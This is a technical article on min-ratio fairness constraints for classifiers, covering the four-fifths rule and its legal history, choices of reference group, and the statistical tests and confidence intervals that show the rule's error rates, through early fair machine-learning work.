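# Min-ratio fairness constraints in classification: keeping every group's positive rate within a fixed fraction of the best group's

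## What a ratio floor requires of a classifier

A min-ratio fairness constraint limits how unevenly a yes-or-no decision may fall across demographic groups. Each group has a positive rate, the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, such as a job interview, a loan or a university place. The lowest rate must be at least a fixed fraction of the highest. That fraction is usually 0.8, which comes from the four-fifths rule in a 1978 US employment guideline. Under the guideline, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In October 2026 the EEOC, which enforces US employment discrimination law, was close to withdrawing the guideline and had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC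 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. By then computer scientists had long been applying the idea, with varying fractions, to programs that make or recommend yes-or-no decisions.

Those programs are binary classifiers, which take a description of a person and return 1 for the positive decision or 0 for the negative one. Most classifiers estimate the probability that the person has some property, for instance that a borrower will repay, and then compare this predicted probability with a threshold. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a commercial example. The vendor pymetrics had job applicants play online games, turned features of their play into a score between 0 and 1, and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of a position's applicants.

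If both kinds of error count equally, no classifier makes fewer errors on average than one that accepts exactly the people whose true probability of a positive label exceeds one half. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) starts from this standard result. It also allows randomised classifiers, which give the positive decision with a probability between 0 and 1. This is a technical convenience that makes it possible to hit any target rate. If 200 applicants share the same score, a plain threshold admits all of them or none, whereas a randomised classifier can admit a quarter of them.

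A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law or an organisation's own policy forbids discrimination. In the 1978 guideline, these characteristics are race, sex and ethnicity. The group's positive rate, which employment lawyers call its selection rate, is the number of members who get the positive decision divided by the number considered. *The Rules of the City of New York*, in the part on automated hiring tools, gives the example of 100 Hispanic women who apply for a position and 40 who get an interview, a rate of 40%.

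### The min-ratio and its pairwise form

Write r_i for the positive rate of group i. The min-ratio is

ρ = min r_i / max r_i,

the lowest group's rate over the highest group's, a number between 0 and 1. A ratio floor τ is the condition ρ ≥ τ. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, call this the τ-rule and state it for any number of groups. With τ = 1 every group must have the same rate, and with τ = 0 anything goes. Celis and colleagues explain the interest in values below 1 by the known deficiencies of perfect fairness; Yang and colleagues add that exact equality often costs a good deal of accuracy.

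The same condition has a second form, which is often easier to work with: ρ ≥ τ holds exactly when

r_i ≥ τ·r_j for every ordered pair of groups i and j.

A classifier meets a ratio floor of τ exactly when r_i ≥ τ·r_j for every two groups i and j, where r_i is group i's positive rate. If the inequality holds for every pair, it holds for the lowest and highest groups, which is the floor. Conversely, for any i and j, r_i is at least the minimum rate, the minimum is at least τ times the maximum, and the maximum is at least r_j. The floor is therefore equivalent to k(k−1) simple inequalities for k groups, or two for two groups and thirty for six. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, a 2021 paper on people who belong to several protected groups at once, lists the lowest-over-highest ratio under "demographic parity" and the smallest of all pairwise ratios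 under "disparate impact", though the two are equal for positive rates.

The pairwise form, r_i − τ·r_j ≥ 0, is also linear in the classifier's decisions, because a group's positive rate is the average of those decisions over its members. If two randomised classifiers both meet the floor, so does any mixture of them. This makes the floor easier to optimise under than ratio constraints in general, which Celis and colleagues warn are non-convex.

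Whether a classifier meets a ratio floor also depends on how finely one divides people into groups. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 60% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. Black and white applicants then have the same positive rate, 50%, and so do men and women, but the min-ratio over the four groups is 0.67. A classifier that meets the floor over the four subgroups also meets it over race and sex taken separately, because a larger group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates.

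*Common fairness metrics*, in the manual for the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, traces the concern behind such a floor to allocation harms, in which systems hand out opportunities unequally, as when a screening tool advances men's résumés more often than women's whatever their qualifications. According to Fairlearn, comparing positive rates makes most sense when the data misrepresent the world or accurately record unjust conditions. The comparison uses only the decisions, so it needs no record of who would have done the job well, but it also can't show how carefully people were chosen. In a textbook example that Fairlearn borrows, a company picks carefully among one group's applicants and carelessly among another's, at identical rates. The min-ratio is 1, but the carelessly chosen hires will probably do worse and leave their group with a bad track record.

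### Three groups, one failed floor

Suppose groups A, B and C have 1,000 applicants each, and a classifier accepts 500, 420 and 360 of them, respectively. The positive rates are 50%, 42% and 36%, so the min-ratio is 36/50 = 0.72, and the classifier fails a floor of 0.8. It violates only one of the six pairwise conditions, the one comparing C with A. B's rate is 0.84 of A's, and C's is 0.86 of B's.

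An operator can repair this by accepting more of C, fewer of A, or a little of each:

| | A | B | C | Accepted in all | Min-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 42% | 36% | 1,280 | 0.72 |
| Raise C | 50% | 42% | 40% | 1,320 | 0.80 |
| Lower A | 45% | 42% | 36% | 1,230 | 0.80 |
| Move both | 48% | 42% | 38.4% | 1,284 | 0.80 |

Both repairs satisfy the constraint, but they affect applicants differently. Raising C gives 40 more people a positive decision, while lowering A takes one away from 50 people and benefits no one, an outcome that critics call levelling down. If the number of places is fixed at 1,280 and B stays the same, the operator has to shift 23 places from A to C, leaving A with 477 and C with 383 (shifting 22 gives a ratio of 0.799, which is too low). The rates also don't determine which members of C should gain. A training procedure makes these choices according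 to its other objective, usually accuracy, so it tends to change the least certain decisions.

The table doesn't show that the best group can change with the classifier. If A's rate falls to 40%, B becomes the best group at 42%, and C needs only 33.6% to pass. Changing a threshold shared by all groups can have the same effect. If A leads at a threshold of 0.5, but many members of B have predicted probabilities just under 0.5 while those of A are mostly very high or very low, B may well lead at 0.4.

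Using real applicant data, Bommasani and colleagues compared each racial group's selection rate with that of the most selected group at each position. White applicants had the highest rate over the whole data set, 58.3%, but their average ratio to the most selected group across 877 positions was 0.962, when it would have been 1 if they had come first every time. In legal occupations, which included only a dozen positions, the average ratio for White applicants was 0.859, lower than the 0.912 for Hispanic applicants.

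If an engineer fixes the reference group before training, the constraint may enforce the wrong inequality, because another group may have the highest positive rate afterward. The pairwise form avoids this by comparing every group with every other, so it includes the right inequality whichever group has the highest rate. Recomputing the maximum at every training step also works, but the maximum has a kink wherever the top group changes, and the usual training methods work better with smooth functions.

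### Accepting everyone, accepting no one

A classifier that gives everyone the positive decision has a min-ratio of 1 and meets any floor. So does one that ignores the applicants and tosses a coin, since every group then has the same expected positive rate. Some classifier therefore always satisfies the constraint, however high the floor and however many the groups, so the problem of finding the most accurate one is always feasible. It also follows that a high min-ratio reported without an accuracy figure is weak evidence of a good classifier.

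A classifier that accepts no one is a more awkward case, because every rate is zero and the min-ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. In the pairwise form the classifier passes, since 0 ≥ τ·0 is true. Whether it should pass is a matter of taste (it does treat every group alike), but whoever writes the software has to choose. A program that divides first may return an error or a meaningless number when a training run drifts towards rejecting everybody. If one group has a rate of zero and another does not, the min-ratio is 0 and the classifier fails every floor above zero.

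### Measured against whom?

So far the ratio has compared each group's rate with the best group's. The 1978 guideline does this, and so does New York City, which defines the impact ratio as a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. Some researchers divide instead by the rate of a fixed, historically privileged group, and others by the rate of the whole population. This choice can change whether a group passes. In the three-group example, C's rate is 0.72 of the best group's, so it fails. If the privileged group, chosen in advance, is B, C's ratio is 0.86 and it passes. It also passes against the whole population, whose rate is 1,280 out of 3,000, or 42.7%, which gives C a ratio of 0.84.

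Audits that compare only two groups often use a fixed reference group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) states the four-fifths rule in terms of the highest group's rate, but its formula divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the privileged group's. The two versions agree as long as the privileged group has the higher rate. If it has the lower rate, the formula gives a ratio above 1 and the test passes, however large the gap. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had language models make hiring, lending and medical triage decisions on profiles that were identical except for names suggesting different races and sexes. They report results relative to white men for convenience but run the four-fifths test against whichever group the model selected most. White men's names got the lowest scores in every hiring comparison where a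 group difference survived statistical correction, though the differences were small. Suppose the gap were wider, with positive rates of 50% for white men and 65% for Black women. The ratio of white men's rate to the best group's would be 0.77, which fails the four-fifths test, but with white men as the fixed reference the ratio would be 1.3, which passes.

A fixed reference group can still be a reasonable choice because it is simpler, and someone concerned with the position of one historically excluded group may not care whether another group does better than the reference. But a floor with a fixed reference does not limit the spread over all groups.

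A weakness of the best-group reference is that a very small group can set it. If the repaired example, with rates of 50%, 42% and 40%, gains a group D with ten applicants, eight of them successful, the min-ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.5 because D's 80% rate becomes the reference. According to the National Law Review, New York's rules let an independent auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the reason along with the category's numbers and rate. Bommasani and colleagues counted only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and called a gap adverse impact only if it was also statistically significant.

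Lawyers also disagree about which people belong in the calculation, and choosing a denominator doesn't settle that. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) describes a dispute over whether the comparison population should be all of New York City, where the applicants come from, or only Brooklyn, which the employer serves. Some plaintiffs have lost because they defined the population too broadly.

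Using the whole population's rate, r̄, as the reference solves the tiny-group problem, since ten people hardly move an average. But it creates a larger problem, because a group with most of the applicants is compared mostly with itself and can clear the floor even when its rate is far below the best group's. If a classifier accepts everyone in a minority that makes up 1% of applicants, and half of everyone else, the population's rate is 50.5%. The majority's rate is 0.99 of that, which is above a floor of 0.8, but only 0.5 of the best group's rate. If the majority's rate is 5% instead, it still clears the floor, at 0.84 of the population's rate, though the min-ratio is 0.05.

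The remedy is to put a ceiling on the groups as well. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1 and require every group's rate to lie between δ·r̄ and r̄/δ. The lowest rate is then at least δ·r̄ and the highest at most r̄/δ, so

ρ ≥ δ·r̄ ÷ (r̄/δ) = δ².

Fairlearn's *Reductions*, the manual's chapter on training under constraints, uses this band and warns that it bounds the ratio between two groups only indirectly. The implied bound is δ², so setting δ to 0.8 guarantees a min-ratio of only 0.64, not the four-fifths a user might expect. This worst case can occur. For example, if 500 applicants have a positive rate of 32% and 400 have a rate of 50%, the population's rate is 40%. The groups' rates are then 0.8 and 1.25 times the population's, at the limits the band allows, and the min-ratio is 0.64. Guaranteeing 0.8 requires δ = √0.8, about 0.894.

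The 0.894 band guarantees the floor but also rejects some classifiers that meet it. If a group making up 5% of applicants has a positive rate of 40% and everyone else has a rate of 50%, the min-ratio is 0.8 and the floor holds, yet the small group's rate is only 0.81 of the population's, which is outside the band. The 0.8 band accepts every classifier that meets the floor, because the population's rate lies between the lowest and highest group rates, but it also accepts some that violate the floor.

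Yang and colleagues use a different ceiling. Their "mean ratio" also compares each group with the population, but they apply the floor to both positive rates and rejection rates. This rules out a minority group that is always accepted, because its rejection rate is zero. The constraint is much looser when positive decisions are rare. Suppose 900 applicants have a positive rate of 9% and 100 have a rate of 19%, so the population's rate is 10%. The larger group's positive rate is 0.9 of the population's, and the smaller group's rejection rate is 0.9 of the population's (81% against 90%). Both groups satisfy a floor of 0.9, but the min-ratio is 0.47. With a population rate of 50%, the same floor keeps every group's positive rate between 45% and 55%, so the min-ratio cannot fall below about 0.82.

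These quantities are easy to mix up because the same software may use more than one of them. Fairlearn's function for measuring a finished classifier divides the smallest group rate by the largest unless the user asks for a comparison with the overall rate. Its training constraint always compares each group's rate with the overall rate. A user can therefore set a ratio of 0.8 for training, measure the result with the default settings and get 0.7, even though the software is working correctly.

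## 1964 to 2006: the four-fifths rule and its statistical critics

The four-fifths rule had a narrower role in employment law than it has in most fairness software today. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but let them use any "professionally developed ability test" that was not designed, intended or used to discriminate. Some employers took this as permission to use any professionally written test, regardless of whom it screened out, as long as they did not intend to discriminate. The EEOC rejected this reading in its first testing guidelines, in 1966, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the EEOC in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

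Until Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the operating departments. That day, the company began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two general aptitude tests and hold a high school diploma. Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued. The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose and ruled for the company on the tests and the diploma. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an employer's good intentions don't make a requirement lawful if it shuts out Black workers and can't be shown to relate to the job. Duke Power had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted performance, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do the work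 well without a diploma.

The Court had only rough evidence of a racial gap, none of it about Duke Power's own applicants. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35. In a different case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included Duke Power's two tests, a ratio of 0.10. The Court ran no statistical test on these figures, and the gaps were so wide that nobody had to decide how low a ratio was too low.

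*Griggs* created what lawyers call the disparate-impact claim, a challenge to a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. Congress wrote its burden of proof into Title VII in 1991, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Unlawful employment practices* (1995 edition). A case can have three steps, which the summary at the head of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) also lists:

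1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The plaintiff has to single out the practice, unless the employer's decision process can't be separated into parts.
2. The employer may then defend the practice by demonstrating that it is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

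A ratio of selection rates matters only at the first step of a disparate-impact case. If the ratio is low, the employer must justify the disparity, and it wins if it has a good reason and there is no better alternative. A ratio floor used to train a classifier applies whether or not there is a good reason for the disparity. Title VII contains no numerical threshold, but its 1991 amendments bar employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. This rules out the most direct way of raising a ratio that is too low on an employment test.

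### What section 4D contains

By the end of 1976 the federal agencies were using two conflicting sets of testing guidelines. In August 1978 four of them (the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor) adopted a single text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The four-fifths rule is in section 4D, at 29 CFR 1607.4. Under it, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is presumed to be evidence of adverse impact, while a rate above four-fifths "will generally not be regarded" as such evidence. Neither clause covers a rate of exactly four-fifths, the minimum that a four-fifths ratio constraint allows.

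The EEOC and its partner agencies then allowed exceptions to the rule in both directions. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the results of the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer kept no records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

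The exceptions about recruiting and discouragement concern who applies, which the ratio does not account for. An employer that recruits hard among a disadvantaged group may attract more applicants who fail, which lowers its ratio. An employer with a bad reputation may discourage all but the most confident applicants and still have an acceptable ratio.

In the preamble, published as *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the agencies called the rule a rule of thumb, meant to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies, and "not a legal definition of discrimination". More than 200 organizations and individuals commented on the draft. Some employers and professionals wanted a test of statistical significance instead, and some civil rights groups thought the four-fifths rule allowed unlawful discrimination. The agencies rejected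 both positions. They answered that most employers don't hire enough people for most jobs to make statistical significance the main criterion, and that courts had already found adverse impact without it, in *Griggs* and other cases.

Two other provisions affect how far the rule carries over to a classifier. The agencies would usually examine the parts of a selection process only if the selection rates of the whole process, the "bottom line", showed adverse impact, and a screening model is often just one part. In *What Happened in Hazelwood*, the statisticians Meier, Sacks and Zabell (1984) read *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a Supreme Court case about a written promotion test, as suggesting that an employer can't use an unvalidated test even if the final proportions are equal. The agencies also excused employers from computing ratios for groups below 2% of the relevant labor force, a cutoff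 like the one in New York City's audit rules.

The Guidelines generally required a validation study, meaning professional evidence that a procedure predicted or sampled job performance, only for procedures with adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that validation was technical and expensive, so employers had strong incentives to keep the ratio above four-fifths. The Supreme Court, however, remarked in 1988 that the rule had not been more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and federal appeals courts have declined to make it the legal test. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a court can find disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and can decline to find it when the ratio is below.

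### Where the 80% came from

The 80% figure is older than the federal guideline. California's Fair Employment Practices Commission published it in October 1972, in interpretive notes by a technical advisory committee on testing. Under these notes, a selection process had an adverse effect only if both the difference in rejection rates was statistically significant at the 5% level and the protected group's acceptance rate was below 80% of the other group's. The Labor Department's contract compliance office adopted the 80% figure in 1974.

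Meier and colleagues, who credit three people for the account, explain how the second condition came to overshadow the first. Compliance officers had trouble running significance tests correctly in the field, so the regulators gave the tests a much smaller role. The federal drafters brought significance back in wording that was easier to administer, but most readers remembered only the four-fifths fraction. They say nobody had proposed that the four-fifths disparity alone should carry weight in court.

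It is harder to establish why the threshold is 80% rather than 75% or 90%. The California definition uses the number without deriving it. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports that the EEOC adopted the rule without any formal analysis or simulation of how it would behave; others did that work later.

### How often an even-handed process fails

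The ratio of selection rates among the people an employer has already judged can be calculated exactly. When someone uses it to infer how the selection procedure would treat further applicants, the measured rates are estimates, and so is their ratio.

Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (*Management Science*), calculated how often the estimate leads to the wrong conclusion. A type I error occurs when the rule flags a procedure under which every group has the same chance of passing, and a type II error occurs when it clears a procedure under which the chances differ. Greenberg computed both error rates for two and three groups over a range of true passing rates and found that both are large in many situations.

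A procedure that treats two groups identically can still fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose each group has 50 people and the procedure selects anyone with probability 50%. The expected number selected is 25 in each group, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a result of 28 and 22 would not be surprising. But 22/28 is 0.79, which fails the rule. Multiplying the two binomial probabilities for each possible pair of counts, then adding the products for pairs whose ratio is below 0.8, gives an overall failure probability of 26%.

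More groups make it worse, because the test compares the luckiest group with the unluckiest. The same calculation, with 50 people in every group and a true rate of 50% throughout, gives:

| Number of groups | Pairs of groups | Chance that the min-ratio falls below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 79% |
| 6 | 15 | 87% |

Larger groups help, but how large they need to be depends heavily on the selection rate. For two groups of n people with the same true rate r, the logarithm of the measured ratio has a standard deviation of roughly √(2(1 − r)/(n·r)). A ratio of 0.8 is 0.223 below equality on the logarithmic scale. Setting 0.223 equal to 1.96 standard deviations, so that chance alone crosses the line 5% of the time, gives

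n ≈ 154·(1 − r)/r.

Even when two groups have the same true selection rate, chance differences can make a procedure fail the four-fifths rule. Keeping the probability of such a failure to 5% requires about 154 people per group when the selection rate is 50%, and nearly 1,400 when it is 10%. With only 200 per group at the 10% rate, an even-handed procedure would fail about 45% of the time. The rule is therefore least reliable for selective decisions, such as hiring for a popular job.

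The rule also easily produces Type II errors. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, the true ratio is 0.70. With 50 people per group, the measured ratio will still reach 0.8 about 28% of the time, and the procedure will pass.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer later simulated more realistic hiring processes, in which applicants faced two hurdles in a row. The pools had 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants and various shares of minority applicants. In the first set of simulations, both groups' scores came from the same distribution, so every flag was false. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and selection rates of 30% or 10%, the rule raised a false flag between 10% and 35% of the time. Such a pool has only 24 minority applicants, so one or two decisions can change the ratio a lot. Requiring a statistically significant result as well as a low ratio removed many of the false flags.

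Their second set of simulations used the group differences that earlier research had found in real selection tools. An employer that used a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview would violate the rule about 75% of the time. Unlike the earlier flags, these reflect a real difference in scores, and adding a significance test reduced them only somewhat. Whether such a procedure is unlawful depends on later steps of the legal analysis, which a ratio can't settle.

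### Two tests of significance

A significance test starts from the hypothesis that the groups have the same true rate and asks how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For two groups with measured rates r₁ and r₂, sizes n₁ and n₂ and a combined rate r̄, the two-proportion z-test computes

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √( r̄(1 − r̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ).

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

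Raghavan and Kim give an example of two firms that both select 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. The first considers 100 men and 100 women, the second ten of each. They rightly call the first firm's disparity clearly more meaningful, but its z is only 1.63, so a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be 5.2.

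The z-test relies on a normal approximation that breaks down when counts are small. Fisher's exact test avoids it by holding the total number selected fixed and counting combinations. If h places go to a pool of n₁ + n₂ people and group membership makes no difference, the chance that exactly k of the places go to the second group is

C(n₂, k)·C(n₁, h − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, h),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. To get the significance level, add up the probabilities of the observed result and of all the more extreme ones.

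The second firm hired five people from ten men and ten women, three of them men and two women. By Fisher's test, a lottery would give women two or fewer of the five places exactly half the time, so the result is no evidence of discrimination. Three and two is also the most even split of five places, so no choice of five people could have passed the four-fifths test. The same holds for one, three or seven places shared between two groups of equal size. Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, a companion to Greenberg's paper, computed exact error probabilities for employers who decide in advance how many people to select.

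A disparity can still be statistically significant when one group is small. In a 1979 case over a fire captains' examination in Illinois, 417 of 562 white candidates passed and 5 of 12 Black candidates did, a pass-rate ratio of 0.56. The court worried about the small number of Black candidates, and apparently nobody had run a significance test. Meier and colleagues ran Fisher's test and found a probability of 0.019 for so few Black passes, below the 0.025 they use as the standard for a one-sided result.

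Both tests assume that applicants are independent draws from their groups. According to *Estimating the demographic mix* (1981), Mark Rosenblum emphasized that the comparison requires ability and qualifications to be distributed similarly in every group and applicants to amount to a random sample. Real applicants are often not a random sample. In an example from Meier and colleagues, 40 of 100 people in one group pass and 60 of 100 in the other, a gap of 2.83 standard errors. If the applicants come in clusters of four who pass or fail together, each group has only 25 independent cases, and the gap shrinks to 1.41 standard errors.

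### When the ratio and the test disagree

With enough data, a very small disparity becomes statistically significant. Suppose a classifier accepts 50% of one group and 47.5% of another, a ratio of 0.95. The z statistic is 1.1 with 1,000 people in each group, crosses the 5% significance threshold of 1.96 at about 3,100, and reaches 3.5 at 10,000. The ratio measures the size of a disparity and the test measures how hard it would be to explain by chance, so neither can replace the other.

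Court cases provide all the combinations. The counts below are from the notes of Meier and colleagues, and z follows from the formula above.

| Case | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Connecticut v. Teal* | 26 of 48 | 206 of 259 | 0.68 | 3.8 |
| *Cormier v. PPG Industries* | 24 of 1,050 | 86 of 2,499 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| *Jackson v. Nassau County* | 40 of 55 | 99 of 113 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
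| *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* | 248 of 277 | 453 of 469 | 0.93 | 3.9 |
| *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* | 3,108 of 3,282 | 5,088 of 5,206 | 0.97 | 7.5 |

*Teal* and *Cormier* have nearly the same ratio, but only the difference in *Teal* is statistically significant, although *Cormier* has more than ten times as many applicants. The company in *Cormier* hired few people, so its rates rest on only 24 and 86 hires. The last two rows have high ratios, but their differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The court in *Moore* did not find the difference substantial, while the court in *Green* found an adverse impact even though the ratio was higher. The railroad in *Green* turned away applicants with a criminal conviction. This excluded 5.3% of Black applicants and 2.3% of white applicants, a large relative difference, but the shares accepted were nearly equal.

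The critics disagreed about what should replace the rule. In 1978 the law professor Elaine Shoben argued for a significance test. Meier and colleagues thought this would be a mistake. Applicants are never quite a random sample, and groups of applicants usually differ a little for reasons unrelated to the employer, so a large enough employer would almost certainly fail a significance test over a trivial gap, and a smaller one would run a substantial risk of doing so. Meier and colleagues calculated that an employer with 320 applicants from each group and pass rates of 65% and 70% has about a 23% chance of a significant result. They preferred to require both a significant difference and a ratio below 80%, close to what California had required in 1972.

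Requiring both conditions avoids false accusations better than requiring either alone, and Roth and colleagues' simulations support this. But adding a second condition can only reduce the number of flags, so a small employer with a badly skewed procedure becomes even harder to catch. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, listed the four-fifths rule and significance testing among the topics on which research had advanced enough to bear on a revision of the Guidelines. The agencies left section 4D unchanged, and it was still in the 2024 edition of the regulations, two years before the EEOC moved to rescind the Guidelines.

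### Intervals for the ratio

A confidence interval shows both the size of the disparity and the uncertainty about it. Besse, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018) brought this approach to machine learning in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*. They derived the large-sample distribution of the ratio and of related fairness measures, and urged using an interval instead of a single value to test for disparate impact.

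A common version works on the logarithm of the ratio, which behaves more like a normal variable than the ratio itself. If R = r₁/r₂, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

s = √( (1 − r₁)/(n₁r₁) + (1 − r₂)/(n₂r₂) ),

and the 95% interval runs from R·e^(−1.96s) to R·e^(1.96s). Each term under the root is roughly one over the number of people selected when selection is rare, which is why *Cormier*, with thousands of applicants and 110 hires, tells us so little. Its interval is 0.42 to 1.04, so the data are compatible with a severe disparity and with none. In *Green* the interval is 0.96 to 0.98. The disparity is certainly real, and as a ratio of acceptance rates it is certainly small.

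The interval also shows that meeting a floor exactly in a sample is weak evidence of meeting it in the population. If a classifier accepts 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group C, the measured ratio is 0.80 and the interval is 0.73 to 0.88. If new applicants resemble these, the true ratio is about as likely to be below a floor of 0.8 as above it. To be 95% confident that the true ratio is at least 0.8, an engineer needs a measured ratio of about 0.87 with groups of this size, and a higher one with smaller groups.

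With three or more groups, this interval no longer has its stated coverage, because the analyst picks the best and worst groups after seeing the data, and chance affects which groups those are. The pairwise form of the floor can be used to correct for this, and the correction needed depends on what the analyst is trying to show.

A classifier violates the floor if even one pair of groups falls below it, so each additional pair tested is another chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. The study of pymetrics's hiring tool, which covered hundreds of positions, also corrected for multiple tests. In the first example, with three groups of 1,000 and positive rates of 50%, 42% and 36%, the lowest ratio was 0.72. That pair is 2.0 standard errors below the 0.8 floor, which is past the one-sided 5% cutoff of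 1.64 when the pair is tested alone. With six ordered pairs the cutoff rises to 2.39, so the shortfall is no longer statistically significant.

To show that a classifier meets the floor, the analyst has to show it for every pair of groups, but the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the classifier violates the floor, at least one pair truly falls short, and that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing its own 5% test. The chance that all the pairs pass can't be higher. However, it may be hard to show that a classifier meets the floor even when it does, since the smallest group needs enough data to pass a comparison with every other group.

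## 2008 to 2015: ratio and additive gap enter computer science

In 2008 computer scientists began searching large files of past decisions for every group that fared worse than others, whereas a lawyer applying the four-fifths rule already knows which employer and which test to examine. To measure how much worse a group fared, some researchers used a ratio of rates and others used a difference. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions.

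In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classification rules, which state how often people with certain characteristics got a certain decision. They showed that deleting race or sex from the data isn't enough, because someone with outside knowledge can still work out whom a harmless-looking rule affects.

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) set out the method in full in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. In their invented example, 25% of all credit applicants in New York City get a bad rating, but 75% of the Black applicants do. Dividing 75% by 25% gives 3, which they call the extended lift. The analyst picks a limit, α, and any rule whose lift reaches α counts as discriminatory.

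Now suppose the file doesn't record race, but 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood got a bad rating, and census data put the neighbourhood at 80% Black. If the applicants match the census, 20 of every 100 are not Black, so at least 75 of the 95 bad ratings went to Black applicants. That means at least 75 of the 80 Black applicants got a bad rating, or about 94%, which is about 3.7 times the city's rate. This is how the method detects redlining, the practice of using a person's address as a stand-in for race.

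The extended lift resembles the min-ratio, but it counts refusals instead of acceptances and compares a group with everyone in the same situation rather than with the best-off group. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added significance tests because small counts distort these measures, as they do the four-fifths rule.

### The additive gap

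The difference of rates became a common measure in machine learning in 2010 as the Calders-Verwer score, named after the two computer scientists who proposed it. The score is the advantaged group's positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. In census data that researchers often use for testing, about 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, which gives a score of 0.19 and a min-ratio of 0.37.

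The score's inventors wanted to keep a classifier trained on such data from reproducing the difference. They tried three changes to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each characteristic as a separate piece of evidence. One adjusted the probability of a positive decision directly, another trained a separate model for each group and then balanced the models, and the third added a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without discrimination.

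*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the additive gap a general definition. A classifier satisfies statistical parity between two groups "up to bias ε" if the groups' chances of receiving any given set of outcomes differ by at most ε. For a yes-or-no decision, this limits the gap in positive rates to ε.

Dwork and colleagues also argued that even ε = 0 is not enough. In one example, the most talented students of one group go into science and engineering, while the most talented of the other go into finance. An organisation that looks for talent only among economics students could pick equal shares of both groups and still choose the wrong members of the first. In another example, an advertiser shows a product equally often to two groups, but in one group it picks people who are likely to want the product, and in the other it picks people who aren't. Both objections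 also apply to a ratio floor, even at τ = 1. They proposed instead requiring classifiers to treat similar individuals similarly. Someone must define similarity for each task, which they describe as one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

### Predicting the group from the data

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, based their method on the four-fifths rule. They defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's positive rate is at most 0.8 times the majority's. They acknowledged that disparate impact in this sense is not illegal by itself and that their definition ignores statistical significance. With more than two groups, they compared each one with the majority as a fixed reference group.

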